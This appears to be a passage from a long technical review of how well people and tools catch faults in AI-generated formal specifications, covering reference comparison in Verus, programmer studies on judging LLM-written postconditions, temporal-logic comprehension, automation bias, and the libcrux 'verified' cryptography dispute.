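The specification in the last row has a perfect postcondition, but it is vacuous because its precondition excludes every input. An evaluation of the postcondition alone would give it full marks.

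The researchers designed this case to check their measurements, so it does not show how often models make the mistake. Houdini's results show that an automatic tool can make it on a large scale. *Spec-Harness* would catch it by scoring the precondition 0 for correctness and the postcondition 0 for completeness. The postcondition scores 0 because a wrong output counts as forbidden only if the precondition admits the input.

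Measurement tools can fail as well. *Beyond Type-checking* also tested specifications that GPT-5.6 had generated in Lean, and 469 results did not count as passes. In 357 of these, the evaluation software itself had reported an error, so counting all 469 as bad specifications would have greatly overstated the number of faults.

### Comparing a specification with a reference

Tests cover only some inputs. *VerusEval* therefore also compares each generated specification with a reference specification for all inputs. Call the generated precondition and postcondition P and Q, and the reference versions P₀ and Q₀. The verifier tries to prove four implications:

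| Implication | Meaning | Possible fault if the proof fails |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ ⇒ P | The generated version admits every input that the reference admits | Precondition too strong |
| Q ⇒ Q₀ | It guarantees at least as much | Postcondition too weak |
| P ⇒ P₀ | It admits no additional inputs | Precondition too weak |
| Q₀ ⇒ Q | It guarantees nothing more | Postcondition too strong |

If all four proofs succeed, the specifications are equivalent. The postcondition that allowed [9] fails only the second proof, because a result can have the minimum length without coming from the collection.

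Wang, Jiang and colleagues applied this comparison, a set of tests and a check for vacuous clauses to 7,081 specifications that Verus had accepted, written by models including GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-Reasoner. Only 42.3% passed all three checks. The rest are not necessarily all faulty, because a failed comparison proof does not establish a real difference. The researchers had firmer evidence, usually a failed test, for about 24% of the accepted specifications, and only a failed comparison proof for another 29%.

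Acceptance was also a poor way to rank models. On the tasks where the researchers could compare both models, Verus's acceptance rate was 24 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-Reasoner than for Llama, but the models did not clearly differ in how many of their specifications matched the reference.

To find out what the tests missed, the researchers made 943 small changes to good specifications. The tests caught 82% of the changes, but none of the 72 that strengthened a postcondition. The tests took their expected outputs from the reference code, which presumably met the stronger postconditions too, so none of those outputs violated them. The tests would miss the first-occurrence clause for linear search for the same reason. A left-to-right loop never returns the later of two matches, so its outputs cannot show that the later match is also acceptable. Someone who knows the intent has to specify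 that, as Faria and colleagues did with assertions that should fail.

Reference specifications contain errors too. Wang, Jiang and colleagues picked out 61 of their 762 references as suspicious, and reviewers found a probable defect in 36 of those. One of these, for finding the smallest value in an array, did not require the result to be in the array. Eleven accepted specifications from five models did require this, and the comparison flagged all of them as different from the reference. After the researchers added the missing requirement, ten of the eleven proved equivalent to the reference.

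*Beyond Type-checking* found a similar error in CLEVER, a benchmark of programming problems in Lean. The reference specification for the area of a triangle has a misplaced condition, so it constrains the result only when the side has length 0. It would allow an area of 999 for a triangle with a side of 2 and a height of 3. GPT-5.6's specification required the correct answer, 3. The automatic comparison could not prove the two specifications equivalent, and a benchmark that counted this as the model's error would have penalised the better one.

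## Whether people can tell a correct specification from an incorrect one

When a generated specification disagrees with its reference, or has no reference, a person has to decide whether it is correct. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well programmers do this. Participants accepted about half of the incorrect postconditions and were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

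### An experiment with 86 programmers

Kaufman and colleagues recruited Python programmers through three large American universities and contacts at software companies. Two thirds were professional developers. Each participant judged about ten items in an online survey that took 45 to 60 minutes. Each item had a short function, an English description of what it should do, and a postcondition written as a Python assertion, which raises an error if its condition is false. Most items also had an English comment explaining the postcondition. Participants had to assume the function was correct, decide whether the postcondition described the function's behaviour accurately, and rate their confidence from 0 to 5.

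The 26 functions came from HumanEval, the set of exercises that Yang and colleagues also used. Each had one correct and one incorrect postcondition, which GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 had written for an earlier study.

One function, "common", takes two lists and returns the values that occur in both, sorted and without repeats. Its correct postcondition requires every returned value to occur in both lists, and the result to be sorted without repeats. The incorrect postcondition takes each element of the first list that is also in the second list and occurs exactly once in the result, sorts these elements, and requires the result to equal the sorted list. The flaw appears only when the first list repeats a shared value. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the postcondition keeps both 1s and rejects [1] because it does not equal [1, 1].

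Of the participants who saw the correct version, 92% recognised it as correct. Only 10% of those who saw the incorrect version recognised that it was wrong. This was the widest gap for any function, and each postcondition had only about 14 judges, so figures for single functions are rough. The overall results are firmer:

| | Correct postconditions | Incorrect postconditions |
|---|---|---|
| Judged accurately | 73.9% | 49.0% |
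| Average time when the judgement was right | 103 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Average time when the judgement was wrong | 108 seconds | 97 seconds |

The participants accepted 74% of the correct postconditions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent but leaned towards accepting. They did better than chance overall, although tossing a coin would also catch about half of the incorrect postconditions. For one function about matching brackets, however, 82% caught the incorrect postcondition and only 18% accepted the correct one.

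Participants' average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 out of 5, regardless of whether the postcondition was correct or whether they judged it correctly. Reviewers who rechecked only the judgments they felt unsure about would therefore miss most of their mistakes. Kaufman and colleagues also found no evidence that programming experience, Python skill, practice at writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy.

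People who caught an incorrect postcondition took 26 seconds longer on average than people who accepted it. They may have found the fault by reading carefully, or they may have spent the extra time confirming a fault they already suspected, so reading more slowly would not necessarily catch more faults.

The tendency to accept machine-generated specifications predates language models. *Understanding User Understanding* (Staats, Hong and colleagues, 2012) reported a similar experiment in which 30 South Korean students judged statements about three Java classes. The statements came from Daikon, a tool that runs a program many times and proposes conditions that held in every run. Depending on the class and the student group, the students misjudged 9% to 32% of the correct statements on average and 26% to 59% of the incorrect ones. They worked on paper and had only about 24 to 42 seconds for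 each statement. Kaufman and colleagues' participants took over a minute and a half per item and did no better on incorrect ones, although the material was different.

### Which faults the programmers were looking for

Kaufman and colleagues called a postcondition incorrect if it was too strong, meaning that it rejected at least one right answer. A weak postcondition could still count as correct.

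The "common" example shows how much this matters:

| Result for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] | Is it right? | "Correct" postcondition | "Incorrect" postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1] | Yes | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty list | No | Accepts | Accepts |
| [1, 1] | No | Rejects | Rejects |

The "correct" version never requires the function to return *all* the shared values. A function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, so the 92% who approved it approved a weak specification. Some participants who rejected other "correct" postconditions may have objected to similar gaps, and their answers would have counted as errors.

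The 49% figure therefore applies to over-strong postconditions. If the code is correct, a verifier will usually expose these without human help, because the proof fails. Human review matters more for misled specifications, which also reject correct answers but pass verification because they match the faulty code.

The study's evidence on weak postconditions comes from a separate question about how completely each postcondition captured the function's behaviour. The researchers compared participants' ratings with the share of deliberately broken versions of the function that each postcondition could detect. Among correct postconditions, the rank correlation between the two was 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Participants rated correct postconditions as more complete than incorrect ones, on average (2.66 versus 2.35).

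Kaufman and colleagues conclude that developers have an intuitive understanding of completeness. The correlation they found is unlikely to be due to chance, but at 0.18 it is very weak and accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the rankings. A reviewer's sense that a postcondition is complete therefore does little to rule out a particular gap in it.

### Explanations in plain English

An obvious remedy is to have the model explain its specification. Before collecting data, Kaufman and colleagues predicted that comments would improve accuracy, depending on their quality. For every postcondition they assembled four kinds of comment, all generated by language models, and they left some items without one. These are the comments for the correct "common" postcondition:

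| Kind of comment | What it tells the reader | Average time, all items |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 94 seconds |
| Exact | Returned values are in both lists, sorted and unique | 115 seconds |
| Over-specified | The same, and each value appears exactly once in both lists | 110 seconds |
| Under-specified | Returned values are in both lists and sorted | 112 seconds |
| Incorrect | The result contains all the shared values | 105 seconds |

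People spent longer on items with comments, but the comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they were exact. The study could have missed a small benefit, since each kind of comment appeared in only about 140 judgements.

Under-specified comments lowered the odds of a correct judgement by 42% compared with exact comments. Participants were right 54% of the time with an under-specified comment and 63% with no comment, but they were more confident with the under-specified comment (4.25 compared with 3.99). The evidence is moderate for the loss of accuracy (p = 0.037, uncorrected for multiple comparisons) and stronger for the rise in confidence (p = 0.005).

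A likely reason is that readers compare the comment with the function's description instead of working through the assertion's code. If the comment leaves out the faulty condition, they find nothing wrong. A comment can also overstate what the assertion checks. The "incorrect" comment in the table describes what the function is supposed to do, but the postcondition does not require it, so someone who relied on the comment would believe that the postcondition ruled out the empty list.

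### How people reached their judgements

Kaufman and colleagues then watched ten more programmers judge five functions each while thinking aloud. Seven were professionals, and only one had a lot of experience with assertions. The programmers used five strategies, often several at once. The last column shows each strategy applied to the incorrect "common" postcondition.

| Strategy | What the person does | What it would reveal |
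|---|---|---|
| Clause comparison | Matches each condition to part of the function or its description | Probably nothing, since "sorted", "in both lists" and "exactly once" all seem to match |
| Logic walk-through | Traces how data flows through the postcondition | The fault, if the person thinks about repeats in the first list |
| Positive example | Tries a case that should pass | Nothing, if the person uses the two examples in the function's description |
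| Negative example | Looks for a right answer that the postcondition rejects | The fault, if the person tries a list such as [1, 1, 2] |
| Intuition | Decides that it looks right or wrong | Probably nothing |

Participants often compared clauses with requirements, which worked well when a requirement was clearly missing. One function had to check that its inputs were whole numbers, and participants quickly noticed that the incorrect postcondition omitted this check. The method works less well when every requirement has a matching clause but one clause is subtly wrong.

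In the survey, postconditions containing type checks or simple arithmetic equalities were easier to judge. "If … then" conditions and conditions on the elements of a list seemed harder, though the evidence for both was borderline. Both forms are common in formal specifications. The linear search postcondition, for example, consists largely of "if … then" clauses about the contents of an array.

Participants used negative examples in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged a postcondition incorrect. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected a fault and used the example to confirm it. People may therefore never try an example that would expose a fault they do not already suspect.

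The ten programmers gave 11 wrong answers out of 50. Seven of the 12 answers that involved intuition were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. Intuition may have caused the errors, or the programmers may have relied on it when a case was too hard for them.

Overall, the participants who explained their answers to a researcher were right 78% of the time. Survey participants would have scored about 56% on the same mix of functions and faults. Having to explain an answer may make people more careful, but the two groups were different people, and everyone who explained their answers had exact comments, which could also account for the gap. Explaining aloud is worth testing as a review technique, though this comparison doesn't prove that it works.

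### How many errors remain after review

The survey results give a rough estimate of what a human review achieves. Suppose a reviewer accepts or rejects each specification and performs like the average participant, accepting 73.9% of the correct ones and 51% of the incorrect ones. If a share *e* of the specifications is wrong before review, the share of accepted specifications that are wrong is:

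0.51e / [0.51e + 0.739(1 − e)]

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 specifications, 200 are incorrect. A reviewer accepts 102 of the incorrect specifications and 591 of the correct ones, so 14.7% of the accepted specifications are still incorrect. The reviewer also rejects 209 correct specifications, more than twice the 98 incorrect ones rejected.

The starting rate of 20% is realistic for unfiltered output from a model. In *ClassInvGen* (2025), 23% of the generated class invariants (conditions an object must always satisfy) failed unit tests. The rate can be much lower when a tool filters its output. *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for C programs that sends rejected annotations back to the model for repair. With GPT-5, about 3.3% of the system's final annotations were wrong.

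| Wrong before review | Wrong ones accepted, per 1,000 | Right ones rejected, per 1,000 | Wrong among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 17 | 252 | 2.3% |
| 20% | 102 | 209 | 14.7% |
| 50% | 255 | 130 | 40.8% |

Review at this level lowers the odds that a specification is wrong by about 31%, whatever the starting error rate. Review becomes hard to justify when few specifications are wrong. If 3.3% are wrong to begin with, the reviewer rejects about 16 correct specifications for every wrong one caught.

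A second reviewer would help less than if people's mistakes were independent, because people tend to miss the same faults. If mistakes were independent and a specification needed both approvals, the share of incorrect specifications would fall from 20% before review to 10.6% among those approved. But nine out of ten people accepted the incorrect "common" postcondition, so a second reader would probably have accepted it too.

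These figures depend on several assumptions:

- Reviewers behave the same way however common errors are. Half of the survey's postconditions were incorrect, and people who expect few errors would probably accept more of everything.
- The faults are as hard to spot as those in the survey.
- Nobody runs a test or a verifier on the specifications.
- "Wrong" means rejecting some right answer, so the accepted specifications may include weak ones that the calculation counts as right.

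*ClassInvGen* had the model generate tests along with the invariants, then used those tests to filter the invariants. None of the remaining invariants failed the unit tests. No human review in these studies did nearly as well.

### Rules for a robot

Research on *temporal logic*, a family of notations for describing how things change over time, gives better evidence about weak specifications. *Signal temporal logic* puts conditions on measured quantities over intervals of time, such as "the robot stays at least two squares from its opponent for the first 30 steps". *Linear temporal logic* describes sequences of states using operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until".

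In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people a simple game of capture the flag on a grid, with a specification in signal temporal logic for the robot's movements. Participants had to decide whether every route that met the specification would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no route could meet it, or that it allowed a losing route, which would make it weak.

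Participants were right 45% of the time. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored about 33%, but always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. Participants were right more often than wrong on valid specifications, but the reverse was true for specifications that allowed a loss.

Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped looking once they found one winning route, although a specification is valid only if every permitted route wins. They call the tendency to answer "valid" an affirmation bias, and they also found signs of it in other researchers' data on linear temporal logic.

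Participants saw the specification as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree, depending on the question. They preferred the text, but here too the format made no significant difference to accuracy. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat higher. They were also very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

In a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had two of three groups work through examples by drawing routes on the grid before answering. To call a specification valid, participants in these groups had to draw three permitted routes that won, and to call it invalid, one permitted route that lost. For one of these groups, software checked whether each route met the specification.

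| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the specification without drawing routes | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, although drawing routes roughly doubled the time taken. With 13 to 15 people per group in the analysis, the study could not have detected a gain of a few points. Overall accuracy was 65%, which does not mean that people had improved since the 2023 study, because there were now only two possible answers and guessing would give 50%. Hurley and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so the affirmation bias may depend on the task.

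The exercise may have encouraged the wrong kind of search. Three winning routes are easy to find for many weak specifications, and drawing them can make the specification look safe. One participant instead imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, which is a better way to look for a weak specification because it starts from unwanted behaviour.

### Misreading the notation

Reviewers may also misunderstand what a specification requires. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked people with some training in linear temporal logic to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

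| Share of answers that were wrong | 57 students, 2021 | 29 researchers, 2021 | 11 students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Reading formulas was easier than writing them, which is encouraging if AI writes them and people only read them. But if a reader has an independent 15% chance of misreading each formula, the chance of reading all five formulas in a specification correctly is only 44%.

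Some misreadings would cause people to miss specific faults. "Red until Green" requires the green light to come on eventually, but half of the students in 2021 and 9 of the 11 in 2022 gave at least one answer that overlooked this. Someone who overlooks it would not notice that the formula forbids a light that stays red forever, and so could approve the formula for a system where that is acceptable.

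Other participants assumed an "always" that the formula did not contain. One formula meant that if the red light is on, it will be on again three steps later. Without "always" in front, this applies only to the first moment, but several people, including four of the researchers, took it as a permanent rule. They would have approved a specification that was much weaker than they thought.

Even a familiar notation can be hard to check by reading. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) tested people on regular expressions, which are patterns that describe permitted text. For each of four problems, a group of 50 people with some regular expression experience read an English description and four candidate patterns. They had to pick the right pattern or answer that none was right. Depending on the problem, 22%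 to 62% answered correctly.

For calendar dates, all four candidate patterns were wrong. One allowed 31 days in April but only 30 in January. Only 26% of the group answered that none was right. Offering several candidates therefore does not protect people who choose by reading alone if every candidate is wrong.

### Good ratings for generated specifications

Reviewers have also rated generated specifications highly. Ma and colleagues asked 17 graduate students, all trained in the study's specification language for C, to review 14 functions. Each function came with five specifications, four from AI tools and one reference version written by people. Without knowing which was which, the students rated each specification from 1 to 5 on how much it helped them understand the program and how well it captured what the program was meant to do.

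| Source of the specification | Helps understanding | Captures intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written reference | 3.99 | 3.95 |
| SpecSyn | 3.78 | 4.07 |
| SpecGen | 4.05 | 3.92 |
| Preguss | 2.80 | 2.93 |
| AutoSpec | 1.61 | 1.62 |

The students clearly distinguished poor specifications from good ones. AutoSpec often produced trivial conditions, and the students rated it close to the minimum. This is evidence that trained readers notice when a specification has little content.

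The students' ratings do not show that they would notice a subtle fault. Suppose they had rated two postconditions for linear search, only one of which allows a result of -7. If nobody noticed the difference, both might average 4. Equal ratings can mean that two specifications are equally good or that readers missed the difference between them. Counting how many known faults people catch avoids this ambiguity.

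The results for SpecGen suggest that the students' ratings missed some differences. Across the whole benchmark, SpecGen's specifications with GPT-5 covered 60% of what the reference specifications required, compared with 76% for SpecSyn, yet the students rated all three about equally. The comparison is imperfect because the students saw only functions for which every tool had produced a specification, and SpecGen may have done better on those.

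### From surveys to verification projects

Unlike verification engineers, the participants in Kaufman and colleagues' survey could not run the code. A few random tests with repeated values would have exposed the incorrect "common" postcondition within seconds. Staats and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people with a static checker could usually remove incorrect statements easily. The survey therefore probably underestimates how often a well-equipped reviewer catches an over-strong specification. Tests and static checkers help much less with weak and misled specifications, because the code satisfies them.

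Real specifications are also longer than those in the survey, which used single functions with one assertion each and excluded postconditions that were very long or trivial. Kaufman and colleagues expect more complex code to make the problem worse. But a developer who has worked on a project for months knows what the program is for, whereas survey participants had a few lines of description and about two minutes.

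The faults came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but nobody has measured whether the remaining ones are easier or harder for people to spot. A model that writes more plausible specifications could make fewer errors while reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

Few participants in any of these studies were verification experts. The results for people familiar with formal methods are not reassuring, but Siu and colleagues had only 13 such participants, and judging routes on a grid was new to them as well. Experts can find weak specifications when they have time and know the subject, as Swamy did with Dijkstra's algorithm. But project accounts like that one include only the faults that somebody noticed, so they cannot show what share of faults experts detect.

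## How trust in a verified result becomes over-reliance

People miss many faults when they judge specifications by reading them, and a message that the code has been verified gives them a reason not to read the specifications at all. The message is usually true, but over-reliance begins when users assume it covers more than the proof did.

### From a true report to a false belief

Suppose a model writes the linear search routine together with the postcondition that permits -7, and Dafny correctly reports success. The developer concludes that the routine searches correctly and puts it into the product without reading the postcondition. Dafny checked that the code satisfies the postcondition, but it did not check whether the postcondition describes a correct search.

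Users can also extend a true report to the assumptions behind the proof or to code outside it:

| What the user takes the report to cover | Why it does not | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The specification | The verifier has no statement of the intent to compare it with | Linear search may return -7 |
| The assumptions | The verifier accepts them without proof | Verus reported no errors for a linked list with 11 "assume" statements |
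| Code outside the proof | The verifier never analyzed it | An unverified program calls a verified binary search on an unsorted array |

The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a function named "inc" that subtracts 1, although most readers would expect it to add 1. The code is provably correct if its only specification is its type, which requires it to take a whole number and return a whole number.

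It is sometimes reasonable to treat a successful proof as evidence about the specification. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians using Lean, discusses an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it, because a slip in the definition of one group would probably make the list wrong and the theorem false. A weak postcondition, however, makes a proof easier, so success is some evidence against an over-strong specification but none against a weak one.

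In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call over-reliance on automation *misuse* and the neglect of useful automation *disuse*. They use *abuse* for cases where designers or managers automate a task without considering the people who still have to oversee it. A tool that inserts a generated specification without showing it to anyone comes close to abuse.

Lee and See also describe *functional specificity*, the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between the parts of a system. A developer with specific trust would trust Dafny to check the proof but still doubt the model that wrote the postcondition. A single green tick for the whole file makes that distinction easy to overlook.

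*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews later work and describes two kinds of error that *automation bias* causes. In a *commission error*, a person follows wrong advice. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. A developer who accepts the postcondition that permits -7 makes both errors, by following the model's wrong suggestion and by missing a problem that the verifier did not flag. The review found that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions did not prevent it.

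### How researchers measure reliance

Counting how often people accept advice does not show whether they rely on it too much, because accepting good advice is sensible. Researchers therefore separate correct from incorrect advice. In the usual procedure, which 20 of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis used, people make a decision, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four outcomes for cases where the person and the AI start out on opposite sides:

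| Person's first decision | AI advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |

Two ratios summarize these outcomes:

Relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

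Relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

Suppose a developer judges 40 specifications and then sees an AI reviewer's verdict on each. In 10 cases the developer was right and the reviewer wrong, and the developer kept their answer in 6, for a relative self-reliance of 0.6. In another 10 the developer was wrong and the reviewer right, and the developer switched in 9, for a relative AI reliance of 0.9. Someone who always followed the reviewer would score 0 and 1. The developer in the example is good at taking correct advice but much worse at resisting incorrect advice, a difference that an overall acceptance rate would not show.

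In the other 20 cases, the developer and the reviewer agreed from the start. If both approved two faulty specifications, an older counting method would count both as over-reliance. The four-outcome method leaves them out because the advice didn't change the developer's decision. These may be the most important cases for verification, since the developer sees no fault and nothing in the tool's output indicates one.

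According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some researchers skip these categories and ask only whether a person makes better decisions with AI than alone. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) compares the AI's advice with the answer the person would have reached unaided. By that standard, a novice who accepts a slightly weak postcondition may be relying on the model sensibly if their own version would have been worse.

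All of these methods are awkward to apply to generated specifications. A developer who receives a finished specification has no initial decision to compare with the final one, and the verifier's message is true, so it doesn't count as wrong advice. A direct test would show the same faulty specifications to two groups, tell only one group that the code had been verified, and compare how many each group accepted. None of the studies described so far did this, so they don't measure how the word "verified" affects acceptance.

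Reliance rates from other tasks are a poor guide to what to expect in formal verification. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from AI systems. Wrong advice misled teams in only 1.7% of cases where they had started with the right answer, and teams missed 3.9% of chances to benefit from correct advice. But when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10%. When one AI system confirmed a team's own wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct advice 64.5% of the time.

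Agreement may be just as persuasive in verification, where one model can write the code, the specification and the tests, and make the same mistake in all three. The proof then falsely appears to be independent confirmation.

### The experiment on insecure code

The best-known evidence that AI help can make programmers overconfident comes from ordinary programming. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, two thirds of them undergraduates, up to two hours for a set of short tasks. They randomly gave 33 participants access to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, while the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could use the web. Two of the researchers checked the solutions for security mistakes.

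| Task | Fully secure, with Codex | Fully secure, without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

The Codex group did worse on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in the encryption task, where about half of the Codex group wrote an insecure solution, such as one using a cipher that is trivial to break, compared with 14% of the others (p = 0.017). In the database task, 36% of the Codex group left the program open to an attack that runs a user's text as a database command, compared with 7% of the others (p = 0.041). But the comparison group had only 14 people, so 14% and 7% represent two people and one person. Across all tasks, after adjusting for experience and security training, the odds of a secure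 answer were about half as high with Codex, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

On every task, people with Codex rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Within the Codex group, people who wrote insecure answers trusted the model more than those who wrote secure ones. Their average trust ratings on the signing task were 3.53 and 1.0, but only one person had a secure answer, so the comparison is weak evidence. The gap was similar on the folder task (4.0 and 1.5), where four people had secure answers.

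One participant's session closely resembles how trust in a verified result becomes over-reliance. Codex produced code that signed messages correctly but insecurely. The participant fixed a missing import, wrote tests to check that the code worked, and submitted it when it passed. The tests correctly showed that signing worked, but they did not check whether it was secure.

Other experiments have not established a general effect. Perry and colleagues mention an inconclusive controlled study limited to C. *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2024) studied 25 people and found that those with GitHub Copilot wrote more secure solutions to the harder problems and about equally secure ones to the easier problem. Current models are far more capable than Codex, so the percentages in the table are a poor guide to the code that people would submit today. Even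 with better code, people could still check one property and feel reassured about another.

### Conditions that may raise over-reliance

Researchers have tested few of the likely causes of over-reliance with specifications or verifiers. Most of the evidence comes from other tasks.

| Condition | Tested with specifications or verifiers? | Evidence from other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Low expertise | Partly: experience did not predict accuracy in the survey of 86 programmers | People with less expertise tend to rely more on AI, especially on complex tasks |
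| Time pressure | No | Monitoring suffers when other tasks compete for attention |
| Automatic insertion | No | Indirect: making people think before accepting advice reduced over-reliance |
| Fluent explanations | Yes, with comments on Python assertions: incomplete comments raised confidence and lowered accuracy | Mixed: some explanations increased over-reliance and others had no effect |
| Volume of output | No | Same evidence as for time pressure |
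| Agreement between AI systems | No | Over-reliance rose above 10% when two systems agreed on a wrong answer |

The evidence that expertise reduces over-reliance is inconsistent. *Explain To Decide* (2023) links over-reliance to being unable to tell whether advice is correct, which suggests that knowledge should help. In Perry and colleagues' database task, people without security experience copied 25% of Codex's outputs, while people with it copied 7%. But the two groups copied about equally often in the signing task. Based on one study, Raees and Papangelis list domain knowledge among the influences that made reliance less appropriate. In verification, the relevant expertise may be knowledge of the program's purpose, which a specialist in proof tools can lack.

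Raees and Papangelis report that people over-rely less when a correct answer is worth clearly more to them than the effort of finding it. This trade-off encourages over-reliance on generated specifications, because reading one takes effort immediately, while the harm from a fault may appear months later and affect somebody else.

Checking takes more effort as models generate more. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who described accepting every change a model proposed without reading it. De Moura argues that writing specifications will restore the careful thought that this habit removes. That may be true when people write the specifications themselves, but a developer can also have a model write them and accept them just as quickly.

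Some students in the Porto experiment said they trusted GPT-4.1 because they could check its answers with Dafny. This fits the mechanism described here, but it is not evidence that they accepted anything wrong.

### libcrux: a dispute about verified cryptography

Two software cases from 2026 show that people can take the label "verified" to mean more than a proof establishes. The first concerns libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library in Rust. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) reports that Cryspen advertised that libcrux "has been formally verified" and offered "the highest level of assurance". Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptography, interpreted these claims to mean that the library was safe to use and free of bugs, which is well beyond what any proof could establish.

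Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software then examined libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities, nine of them in unverified code. Symbolic Software's follow-up post, *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*, explains several of them, referring to Cryspen as CE Labs. For example, hpke-rs numbers encrypted messages with a 32-bit counter. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter returns to zero and repeats numbers that must be unique, which can let an attacker forge messages.

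GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) records a separate flaw in an unverified fallback for ARM processors that lack a particular instruction. The fallback gave wrong results, which led to incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures. Cryspen had fixed the flaw before the dispute began.

Kobeissi places the other four in verified specification and proof code. One is in the specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that should resist quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses numbers below 3,329 into d bits. To decompress a value x, it multiplies x by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Computers that drop the fraction can round by first adding half the divisor:

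Correct: (3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d

In the specification: (3329x + 1664) / 2^d

The number 1,664 is correct for compression, where the divisor is 3,329, and somebody had apparently copied it. With d = 1, the specification decompresses 0 to 832 instead of 0.

The Rust code used the correct formula, so checking the proof should have failed and exposed the mistake. Symbolic Software found that the build settings told F\* to accept the relevant module without checking its proofs, while the project's status page listed the module's correctness as verified. The same thing had happened to a lemma stating that 12-bit values (0 to 4,095) fit into a single bit. In both cases the documentation was misleading, because the verifier had never confirmed the result.

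Cryspen replied before the follow-up post appeared. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen co-founder Bhargavan (2026) wrote that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code" and that not all of libcrux was verified. Bhargavan admitted introducing the fallback bug and said the company had begun revising its documentation to describe its guarantees more precisely, but also emphasized that libcrux was still in pre-release and that verified libraries need testing and review as much as any others.

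Bhargavan supported this with the history of HACL\*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified F\*. In nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Bugs turned up more often in the 1,800 lines of unverified helper code, less than 1% of the size of the verified part.

The two sides partly disagree about what counts as verified code. Kobeissi includes specifications and proofs, and some of those were plainly wrong. If the term means only the Rust code that runs, the two ML-KEM specification errors do not contradict Bhargavan, because the Rust code was correct in both places. For the same reason, an attacker could not have exploited the errors directly, so "vulnerability" is too strong a word for them. But the status page listed the library's proof as complete, which is impossible when the code contradicts the specification.

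Cryspen accepted some of the criticism. Its security advisory, listed by GCVE as *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the issues it fixed. *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a flyingpenguin blog post that strongly sides with Kobeissi, reports that Cryspen later filed further advisories with the severity ratings Kobeissi had proposed.

Neither side showed that a language model had written the faulty specifications. Symbolic Software traces both ML-KEM specification errors to a change that Bhargavan made in August 2024, and the false lemma to another Cryspen developer in March 2025. All three look like ordinary human slips. The case is evidence that a "verified" label can cover unchecked proofs and unverified code, but it isn't evidence of errors in AI-generated specifications.

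It also isn't direct evidence of over-reliance by users. Signal's cryptography code depends on hpke-rs, but nobody has reported what Signal's engineers believed about it. They may have adopted the flawed library because they read the status page and relied on it, or they may have adopted it after testing it carefully themselves.

### lean-zip: a flaw outside the proof

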